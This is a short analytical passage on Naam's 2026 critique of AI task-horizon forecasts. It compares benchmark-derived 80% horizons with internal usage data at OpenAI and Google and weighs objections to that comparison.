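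*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models, 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Extending the trend to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

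This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against the trend on the benchmark itself, because the internal work differs from METR's tasks in content and scoring. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection, as well as the possibilities that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison and that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, is far ahead of both companies.
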